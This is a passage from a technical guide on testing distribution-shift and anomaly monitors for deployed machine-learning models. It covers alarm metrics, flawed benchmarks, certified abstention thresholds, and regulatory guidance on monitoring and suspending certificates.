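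"False alarm rate" also has two meanings. Iovine and colleagues use it for the share of alarms that are false, excluding repeated alarms, while Cerqueira and colleagues use it for the number of false alarms per unit of time. Suppose a monitor detects 27 of 30 injected shifts in a 90-day test and raises three false alarms. The share is 3/30, or 10 per cent. If the tester instead injects 300 shifts and the monitor detects 270, with the same three false alarms, the share falls to about 1 per cent, but staff still face one false alarm a month. False alarms per day are therefore more useful for planning.

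Detection delay should appear beside the number of missed shifts, because missed shifts have no delay to include in the average. A detector that catches only the most obvious shifts can look very fast. Iovine and colleagues combine the measures into one score:

(share of shifts detected) × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − average delay / permitted delay).

A monitor that detects 80 per cent of shifts, with 10 per cent of its alarms false and an average delay of half the permitted time, scores 0.36. So does one that detects only 40 per cent, with no false alarms and an average delay of a tenth of the permitted time. An owner whose priority is to avoid missing shifts would want the first.

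Detectors that track a model's errors need testing with the model they will monitor. Iovine and colleagues compared three detectors on one simulated stream, using a score that rewards short delays, few missed shifts and long intervals between false alarms. One of the detectors, DDM, ranked first with a naive Bayes classifier and last with a decision tree.

### Confusing anomalies with shifts

A separate count should show how often the monitor mistakes one kind of event for another. The results in this table are invented.

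| Injected event | Reported as single anomalies | Reported as a burst | Reported as a shift | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single anomalies | 78 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 50 bursts | 6 | 33 | 9 | 2 |
| 50 sustained shifts | 3 | 8 | 35 | 4 |

The most serious problem may be the two single anomalies reported as shifts. The invented stream has 50 anomalies a day, so an error rate of 2 per cent would cause an average of one false alarm a day. The 90-day replay tests this error rate more thoroughly than the 100 injections because it contains about 4,500 ordinary anomalies.

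Misclassifying the eight shifts as bursts might be acceptable if the monitor corrects the classification soon afterwards. The tester should therefore record the classification at several fixed points, such as 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 inputs after the event begins.

### Why the area under the ROC curve says little

Researchers often summarise an anomaly score's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. When anomalies are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the AUROC is high.

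Suppose two scores each rank the 50,000 inputs from one day of the invented stream, 50 of which are anomalies. Score A places every anomaly above 99 per cent of the normal inputs but below the other 1 per cent. Score B places 40 anomalies above every normal input and places the other ten at random among the normal inputs.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Anomalies among the 40 highest scores | 0 | 40 |
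| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Score A has the higher AUROC, yet reviewers would have to check about 500 normal inputs before reaching the first anomaly. Errors on 1 per cent of normal inputs lower the AUROC only slightly, even though those inputs outnumber the anomalies by ten to one. The precision–recall curve reveals the problem because it shows precision at each level of recall. Neither the AUROC nor the area under the precision–recall curve tests the threshold the monitor will use, which Olteanu and colleagues regard as part of the model.

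Rare anomalies also make the AUROC easy to inflate by repeating an experiment and reporting only the best run. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) generated scores that contained no information about where the anomalies were, using 250 time series with a median anomaly rate of 0.34 per cent. Lyu then counted how often the best of several attempts reached at least 90 per cent of the best real detector's result. For the AUROC, this happened on 4 per cent of series with one attempt and 60 per cent with 41 attempts. For the area under the precision–recall curve, the figures were 2 and 8 per cent. The six real detectors were fairly simple, so random scores might look worse against stronger competition.

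### Why point-adjusted scores flatter detectors

In a time series, one anomaly may last for hundreds of readings. Under point adjustment, a detector that flags any one of those readings gets credit for all of them. The reasoning is that one flag may be enough to alert an operator, but the rule also rewards random guessing.

As an invented example, take 10,000 readings with five anomalies of 100 readings each, and flag 2 per cent of all readings at random. This produces about 190 wrong flags and ten right ones, for an F1 score of about 0.03. But the chance of hitting each anomaly at least once is

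1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Point adjustment therefore counts about 434 of the 500 anomalous readings as detected, while the number of wrong flags stays at 190, so the F1 score rises to about 0.77.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that a random score can match the best published methods when results are evaluated with point adjustment. Point adjustment also raises the scores of real detectors. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

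One fix gives full credit only when the detector flags a minimum share of the anomaly. In Lyu's check on artificial data, setting that minimum at 20 per cent cut a random detector's score from 0.90 to 0.28. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another variant, which counts an anomaly as detected only if the detector flags one of its first few readings. This suits streaming better, because a late flag may leave no time to act. With a limit of ten readings, the random detector in the invented example would have only an 18 per cent chance of detecting each anomaly.

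### Faults in public benchmarks

Public benchmarks can help an owner choose which detectors to try, but many have serious faults. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular collections from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA, and a set of server records. They found anomalies that were too easy to detect, too common, wrongly labelled or concentrated near the end of the recording.

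In a test of how difficult the Yahoo series are, a single line of basic code was enough to find the anomalies in 316 of the 367. The settings were chosen separately for each series with the labels in view, so this does not show that one simple rule would work in practice. But because such basic code can do so well, a high score on these data is little evidence for a complicated method.

In some NASA series, more than half of the test data belongs to one continuous anomaly. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes a data set in which a single anomaly contains about 65 per cent of all anomalous readings. Point adjustment counts a whole anomaly as detected if any reading in it is flagged, so one chance flag within that anomaly would give a recall of about 65 per cent.

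The Numenta benchmark includes the New York taxi counts that Zhang and colleagues used to test e-LORD. The benchmark labels five events in these counts, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven more that deserved a label, including Independence Day and a large protest. They also attribute the anomaly labelled as the New York marathon to a clock change on the same day. Some of the flags that Zhang and colleagues counted outside the five labelled events may therefore have been correct.

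Numenta's scoring rule gives more credit for early detection, which is a sensible aim for a live monitor. Wu and Keogh found the score very hard to interpret and wrote that almost nobody used it. Koch and colleagues later used it, alongside the area under the precision–recall curve, to compare 26 streaming methods.

### Repaired and newer collections

Wu and Keogh released a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, with 250 series that each contain one labelled anomaly. For some series, they confirmed a subtle anomaly with a second measurement, such as an electrocardiogram recorded alongside a pulse signal. For others, they created a plausible anomaly, for example by replacing one step in a recording of a limping person's right foot with a step from the left foot.

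In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos object that real series usually contain several anomalies and that the archive leaves other suspicious stretches unlabelled. Their 2024 benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series from 40 data sets, which four people checked with the help of detection algorithms. It uses separate series for tuning and for the final comparison. Simple statistical methods often did better than large neural networks, especially on series with one variable.

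TSB-AD was still the main benchmark in 2026. *PaAno* (2026) and *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) both use it, *PaAno* without point adjustment. *TAB* (2025) is a newer alternative. The main TSB-AD measure, VUS-PR, averages the area under the precision–recall curve over several tolerances for flags just before or after an anomaly. *LEAP* (2026) lists published scores of up to 0.48 out of 1 on the multivariate series, but warns against ranking methods by small differences because the test conditions varied.

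VUS-PR's tolerance can also inflate the score of a detector that guesses at random. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that random guessing averaged 0.03 on TSB-AD with no tolerance and 0.16 with tolerances of up to 128 readings. The paper's replacement measure, AutoVUS, chooses a tolerance for each anomaly by comparing the detector with random guessing, and it gave random guessing 0.04. The evidence for AutoVUS so far comes from its designers.

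Even a well-labelled benchmark may not predict a live monitor's precision. Anomalies make up about 5 per cent of readings in the TSB-AD evaluation sets, compared with 0.1 per cent of inputs in the invented stream. The monitor that had a precision of 7.4 per cent in the invented stream would reach about 81 per cent at the higher rate. TSB-AD tests only anomaly detection, and the benchmarks by Cerqueira et al. and Iovine et al. test only shift detection, so none of them measures how often a monitor confuses anomalies with shifts.

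For images, a monitor's test score can depend on how the tester labels pictures that have changed only in style. A monitor that flags all of Guérin and colleagues' brightened photographs gets a perfect score if the test counts them as anomalies and a terrible one if it counts them as normal. An owner should report results for style-changed pictures separately from those for unfamiliar objects, and include the model's accuracy on the style-changed pictures.

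### Leaks and easy tests

A test gives overly optimistic results if information from it leaks into the monitor's design. This can happen when the training data contains near-copies of the test data, or when each reading is scaled by the average of the whole recording, which includes later readings that a live monitor would not have. The owner can avoid this by using the oldest data for the reference set, later data for choosing settings and the most recent data for the final test.

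Choosing a threshold on the final test data invalidates the sample-size calculation. A detector that averages one false alarm every 30 days has a 5 per cent chance of raising none in 90 days. If the owner tries 20 settings with that false-alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one setting raises none is 64 per cent. Settings tested on the same traffic usually raise false alarms on the same inputs, so the real figure would be lower, but the chosen setting still needs to be tested on another 90 days of new traffic.

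Thresholds can also fit the injected anomalies too closely. Cerqueira and colleagues choose each detector's settings on all but one data set and test the detector on the one left out. An owner with a single stream can hold out a type of fault instead, for example by choosing settings with blur and noise and testing them with fog.

Injected anomalies are often easier to detect than real ones. A tester may insert a value ten times the normal maximum, while a failing sensor drifts by a few per cent. If the inputs are images, saving the altered ones in a different file format can also make them detectable, regardless of their content. To check for this, the tester can pass some normal inputs through the injection program without changing their content. If the monitor flags these more often than other normal inputs, it is reacting to traces left by the program.

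The tester can also look for a one-line rule that finds the injected anomalies, following Wu and Keogh's approach. If a limit on brightness catches them all, the test needs subtler anomalies. Injecting each anomaly at several strengths shows where the monitor begins to miss it, and recordings of past incidents can show whether real faults were stronger or weaker than that.

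## Using anomaly scores in certification

Measured error rates and delays can support a certificate, a guarantee stated with the conditions under which it holds. A certificate for predictions limits how often a model's answers may be wrong, and the system abstains from answering when an input looks too risky. A certificate for a system is an approval to operate under stated conditions, such as an aviation authority's approval of a landing aid. Approvals can last for years, so their holders have to keep checking that the conditions still apply.

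### Certifying when to answer

Suppose a model gives each input a risk score and answers only if the score is at or below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The owner wants the highest coverage that keeps the selective risk below a stated limit.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) certify the threshold with the Learn-then-Test procedure. They fit the risk score and choose candidate thresholds on one half of the held-out labelled data, then test the candidates on the other half, in order from strictest to most permissive. A candidate passes if the upper confidence limit on its selective risk is below the owner's limit. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed. If none passes, it abstains on every input.

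This invented example uses a risk limit of 10 per cent and 90 per cent confidence.

| Threshold | Inputs answered | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | Pass |
| 0.10 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 6.6% | Pass |
| 0.15 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.20 | 260 | 21 | 8.1% | 10.7% | Fail |

The system will answer inputs with a risk score of up to 0.15. The threshold of 0.20 has an observed error rate below 10 per cent, but it fails because 260 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above the limit.

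Testing thresholds in a fixed order keeps the chance of certifying one whose true risk is too high at or below 10 per cent, however many candidates there are. The procedure cannot certify any such threshold without first certifying the strictest of them, which has at most a 10 per cent chance of passing.

Certifying a low error limit requires a lot of data. Even with no errors, certifying a limit of 10 per cent takes 22 answered inputs, 5 per cent takes 45 and 1 per cent takes 230. The full method of Saeed and colleagues never exceeded a 5 per cent limit, but only because it abstained on almost all inputs, including every normal input in five of six runs.

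The certified limit applies to the answered inputs as a group, so the chance that an individual answer is wrong may be much higher than the limit. The limit also holds only if new inputs are exchangeable with the data used for certification, and a distribution shift can break that condition.

### Why distance is a poor measure of risk

Saeed and colleagues tested certified abstention on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message to the right department. Their risk score combines signals such as the highest probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues trained the score to predict errors on normal data and on two other data sets, which served as examples of shifted inputs.

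They left out the distance between an input's features and the reference data because a risk score trained on two example shifts could learn to treat every unfamiliar input as a likely error. As Guérin and colleagues also found, a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. A risk score based on distance alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger, little or no better than guessing.

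The distance from an input to each known data source's reference set determines which threshold applies. The system finds the nearest source and, if the distance is within that source's usual range, assigns the input to it and uses the threshold certified for it. All other inputs get the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on the original data and one on the example shifts.

The table shows results for nine kinds of shifted data with a risk limit of 10 per cent. Saeed and colleagues trained each model three times, which gave 27 tests per model. The smaller model has 0.6 billion parameters and the larger has 4 billion.

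| Rule for answering | Coverage, smaller | Risk, smaller | Tests over limit, smaller | Coverage, larger | Risk, larger | Tests over limit, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Conformal set with one option | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Learned uncertainty score, one threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
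| SHIFT-JEV, threshold chosen by distance | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV, stricter threshold for all inputs | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 |

The learned scores stayed within the limit more often than the model's highest probability did, especially with the smaller model. Conformal sets did badly because they guarantee how often sets contain the right option overall, and the error rate can be higher among sets with only one option.

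Choosing the threshold by distance made little difference, because the threshold certified on the example shifts was often no stricter than the normal one. Using the stricter of the two thresholds for every input gave the fewest violations, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule while analysing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new data. The 27 tests also reuse the same inputs with different training runs, so they are weaker evidence than 27 separate trials.

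One test removed the correct option from the list, which made every possible answer wrong. The full method still answered about 60 per cent of these inputs. Distance could not reveal the problem, because removing the option did not change the text.

### Using the stricter threshold after an alarm

An alarm from a shift detector also switches the whole stream to the stricter threshold. Saeed and colleagues tested this on streams of 200 normal inputs followed by 200 from a shifted source. CUSUM detectors that tracked the distance or the risk score detected nearly all changes to new topics or unfamiliar classes, usually within about a dozen inputs.

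When only the class frequencies changed, detectors based on confidence or distance found at most 1 per cent of the shifts. A test that compared the frequencies of the model's recent predictions with their usual values found 95 per cent with the smaller model and 99 per cent with the larger, after about 36 inputs. It also raised false alarms on 6 and 10 per cent of unchanged streams, above the intended maximum of 5 per cent.

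Fewer streams exceeded the 10 per cent risk limit with the switch than with a single fixed threshold, but the improvement depended on the shift. On a test of general knowledge, the share of streams over the limit fell from 98 to 44 per cent with the smaller model and from 100 to 84 per cent with the larger. On customer requests that often matched none of the offered options, the share rose from 20 to 38 per cent with the smaller model. Coverage on those requests fell from 14 to 5 per cent without making the remaining answers safer.

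The switch can also withhold good answers after a benign shift. When some news topics became ten times as common as others, the smaller model with the single threshold answered 87 per cent of inputs, and 5.4 per cent of those answers were wrong, well within the limit. With the switch, it answered only 76 per cent of inputs.

Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they report how often the limit failed in tests. A stricter threshold is therefore a precaution, and the owner still needs labels from the new conditions to certify it.

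### Guarantees for streams with unknown shifts

Another way to handle shifts is to limit the average error rate over time. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) applies this to systems that predict a range for the next value, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. A prediction misses if the true value falls outside the range, and the system abstains by giving an unbounded range.

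Fang proves that without assumptions about the shifts, no system that gives bounded ranges can keep the chance of a miss below a stated limit for every prediction. The system has to choose each range before the true value is known. If the distribution changes at that moment, the next value can be almost certain to fall outside the range, whatever bounded range the system chose.

The average over all predictions so far can absorb such a failure if earlier predictions have left enough room. Let ν_i be the true chance that prediction i misses and α the limit on the average. A system that must allow for a sudden shift can safely give a bounded range at time t only if

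ν₁ + ν₂ + … + ν_{t−1} + 1 ≤ αt.

The added 1 counts the next prediction as a miss. At the start, the system has no earlier predictions to offset that miss. With a limit of 5 per cent, it therefore has to abstain on the first 19 inputs, because one miss in 19 would exceed the limit.

In practice it has to wait longer, because it observes misses but not their true probabilities. Fang starts from adaptive conformal inference, a method that widens the next range after a miss and narrows it after a success. The new version sets the permitted miss rate for the next range to

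η_{t+1} = α + γ(αt − S_t − m_t − B),

where S_t is the number of misses so far, m_t is a margin for statistical error, B is a buffer against further misses and γ controls how quickly the ranges adapt. The system abstains when η is zero or negative. Each abstention adds α to the allowance without adding a miss, so η rises until the system can answer again.

Fang's formula requires abstaining on roughly the first 310 inputs with a 5 per cent limit, 95 per cent confidence and the margin that gave the narrowest ranges. In the invented stream, that would take nine minutes if every label arrived before the next input. A 1 per cent limit would require about 1,550 abstentions. The method as stated could not work with labels that take thirty days to arrive, because it needs each result before it makes the next prediction.

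Fang simulated 10,000 predictions with shifts after 4,000 and 7,000, and repeated this 500 times. The new method kept the true average miss rate below 5 per cent throughout every run. Ordinary conformal prediction exceeded that limit in every run, and adaptive conformal inference did so in almost every run. The new method abstained on 16 per cent of the first 4,000 inputs and 3 per cent of later ones, and its ranges were slightly wider than those of the adaptive method.

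An average over the whole history can hide a recent failure. If predictions had missed 3 per cent of the time for 100 days, every prediction could miss for the next two days before the average passed 5 per cent. Fang also offers a guarantee for recent periods, but it works well only if the period grows with the stream. With a fixed window of 500 inputs, the method abstained 96 per cent of the time.

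### What official texts ask of monitoring

Many official texts on AI monitoring are guidance or drafts, so an owner who cites one in an application should check its current status.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*, which covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA describes the paper as a set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but may refer to it in individual certification projects. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

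In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) treat monitoring whether inputs fit the intended distribution as a prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data in aviation. They also require that performance guarantees still hold when the network moves from the development computer to the one on the aircraft. The report came from a joint project of EASA and the flight software company Daedalean, and its findings do not bind EASA in future approvals.

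Article 72 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. EASA's rules provide the framework for aviation.

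The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek advance approval for some future changes, which they can then make without a new application each time. Its nonbinding guidance on predetermined change control plans, first issued in final form in December 2024, recommends that makers describe the planned changes, their risks and how they will be tested. A nonbinding draft guidance of January 2025 also recommended plans for monitoring the performance of AI-enabled devices in use.

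The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) on 9 March 2026. The report collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers and sets no requirements. Workshop participants described a lack of trusted standards and asked how to set performance baselines and thresholds for corrective action. They also lacked good labels and found drift hard to detect. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The open questions listed in NIST's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, include how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing.

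### A chain of evidence

An owner can organise the evidence for approval as a chain, from the stated operating conditions to the action taken after an alarm. Each link needs its own test, because a good result for one does not make up for a failure in another.

| Link | Claim | Test | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The monitor recognises conditions outside the approved range | Try conditions just inside and just outside the range | Conditions that nobody listed |
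| Reference set | The stored scores represent normal use | Score new normal inputs from every season and source | Rare normal inputs missing from the set |
| Flag guarantee | The monitor flags at most a stated share of normal inputs | Count flags on new normal traffic | Anomalies with ordinary scores |
| Shift alarm | The monitor detects stated kinds of shift within a stated delay | Inject shifts of different kinds and strengths | Shifts that do not affect the score |
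| Fallback | The system reaches a safe state in time | Trigger test alarms and run the fallback on shifted inputs | A fault that also affects the fallback |

The fallback needs to be tested on inputs that trigger the alarm as well as on normal inputs. If fog causes the alarm, a simpler model that uses the same camera may fail too. If the monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful shifts of a certain kind and the fallback works in 95 per cent of the cases it detects, together they handle about 86 per cent of those shifts.

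The tests also let the owner estimate how many extra errors the model will make before the fallback takes over. Suppose a shift raises the invented classifier's error rate from 4 to 10 per cent, the alarm comes after 5,000 inputs, and staff take another 520 inputs to respond. The model will make about 330 more errors than usual in that time. An approving body can judge whether that number is acceptable more easily than it can judge a detection threshold.

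### Why a quiet monitor is not proof of safety

A false-alarm guarantee does not limit the number of missed shifts, so the owner needs separate evidence that the detector catches each kind of shift the certificate is meant to cover.

How much a period without alarms reassures the owner depends on how likely the monitor was to detect a problem. Suppose harmful shifts occur in one calendar quarter in ten, and the monitor detects 80 per cent of them before the quarter ends. It also has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a quarter without a shift. After a quarter with no alarm, the probability that a harmful shift occurred in that quarter falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

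If the harmful shift changes only the correct labels and the monitor has no access to them, a quarter without alarms leaves the probability that the shift has occurred at 10 per cent.

Individual inputs that pass a monitor can be risky too, as the landing study by Dario and colleagues showed.

### When to suspend a certificate

The owner and the approving body should agree on the conditions for suspension before deployment, because finding the cause of an alarm may take days. The following rules are a proposal based on the evidence above, not an official standard.

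| Event | Predictions | System approval | What restores normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged input | Abstain on that input | Continues | No further step |
| Conditions outside the ODD | Abstain | Does not apply in those conditions | A confirmed return to the ODD |
| Alarm with unknown cause | Use a stricter threshold or abstain | Suspend where errors could cause serious harm | A diagnosis and the matching repair or test |
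| Confirmed benign shift | Certify a new threshold | Continues if the new conditions are within the ODD | A new reference set and threshold |
| Confirmed harmful shift | Abstain on affected inputs | Suspend for the affected conditions | A repair or retrained model that passes new tests |
| Unapproved change to the model or its settings | Abstain | Suspend | Undoing the change, or new calibration and approval |
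| Monitor failure | Abstain, or send inputs to a person | Suspend if the approval depends on the monitor | A repaired monitor and a check of inputs received meanwhile |

A benign shift can invalidate the certificate for a model's predictions while the system's approval remains valid. The certificate's threshold depends on new inputs being exchangeable with the original ones, but the approval may have covered the new conditions from the start. For example, a daytime vehicle detector approved for rain might need a new abstention threshold in a wet season even though its error rate is still acceptable.

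Suspending the approval on every alarm is reasonable if false alarms are rare and quick to resolve. With one false alarm per 90 days of operation and one day to investigate it, the system would be suspended for about 1 per cent of the time. With a false alarm every ten hours, it would be suspended most of the time. If false alarms are that frequent, the owner could switch to the fallback after each alarm and suspend the approval only if a second, more reliable check confirms the alarm.

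### Restoring and renewing a certificate

A return to normal scores is not enough to restore a certificate, because a monitor that updates its own reference can start to score a fault as normal. If the cause was a broken sensor, the owner can repair it and compare new readings with a trusted source. After a lasting change in the inputs, the owner needs labelled data from the new conditions.

Suppose the hypothetical classifier has returned to its usual error rate of 4 per cent, and the owner wants to show with 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below the 5 per cent limit. A random sample of about 2,800 labelled inputs gives a 90 per cent chance of passing this test. Collecting that many takes about six days at 500 labels a day. If the true rate were 3 per cent, far fewer labels would be enough.

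Repeating a failed test until the model passes weakens the guarantee. A model whose error rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 10 per cent chance of passing each test, but up to a 41 per cent chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The owner should fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted chance of wrongly passing a model among them.

Saeed and colleagues' experiments with retrained models show that a renewal based on few labels can be unreliable. Their system accepted an updated model only if it did significantly better on new data and its accuracy on earlier data fell by no more than 5 percentage points. This rule rejected every update when nothing had changed. But with only 80 new inputs, it also rejected updates with gains of 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points on one data set, because the gains could have been due to chance.

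They then certified new thresholds on 160 labelled inputs from each data source. On the original data, the smaller model answered 64.5 per cent of inputs and was wrong on 11.6 per cent of those answers, above the 10 per cent limit. On financial news messages, it answered only about five of 400 inputs and got two wrong. Based on these figures, which come from a single training run, an approving body should probably ask for a larger sample before restoring a certificate.

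Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe also asked how far anyone can trust a company's internal compliance monitoring. An approving body can depend less on the company by inspecting the full alarm record, including alarms that staff dismissed, and by choosing which inputs to label for the renewal test. A fixed expiry date would require this test even without an alarm, giving the owner a chance to find shifts that the monitor missed.
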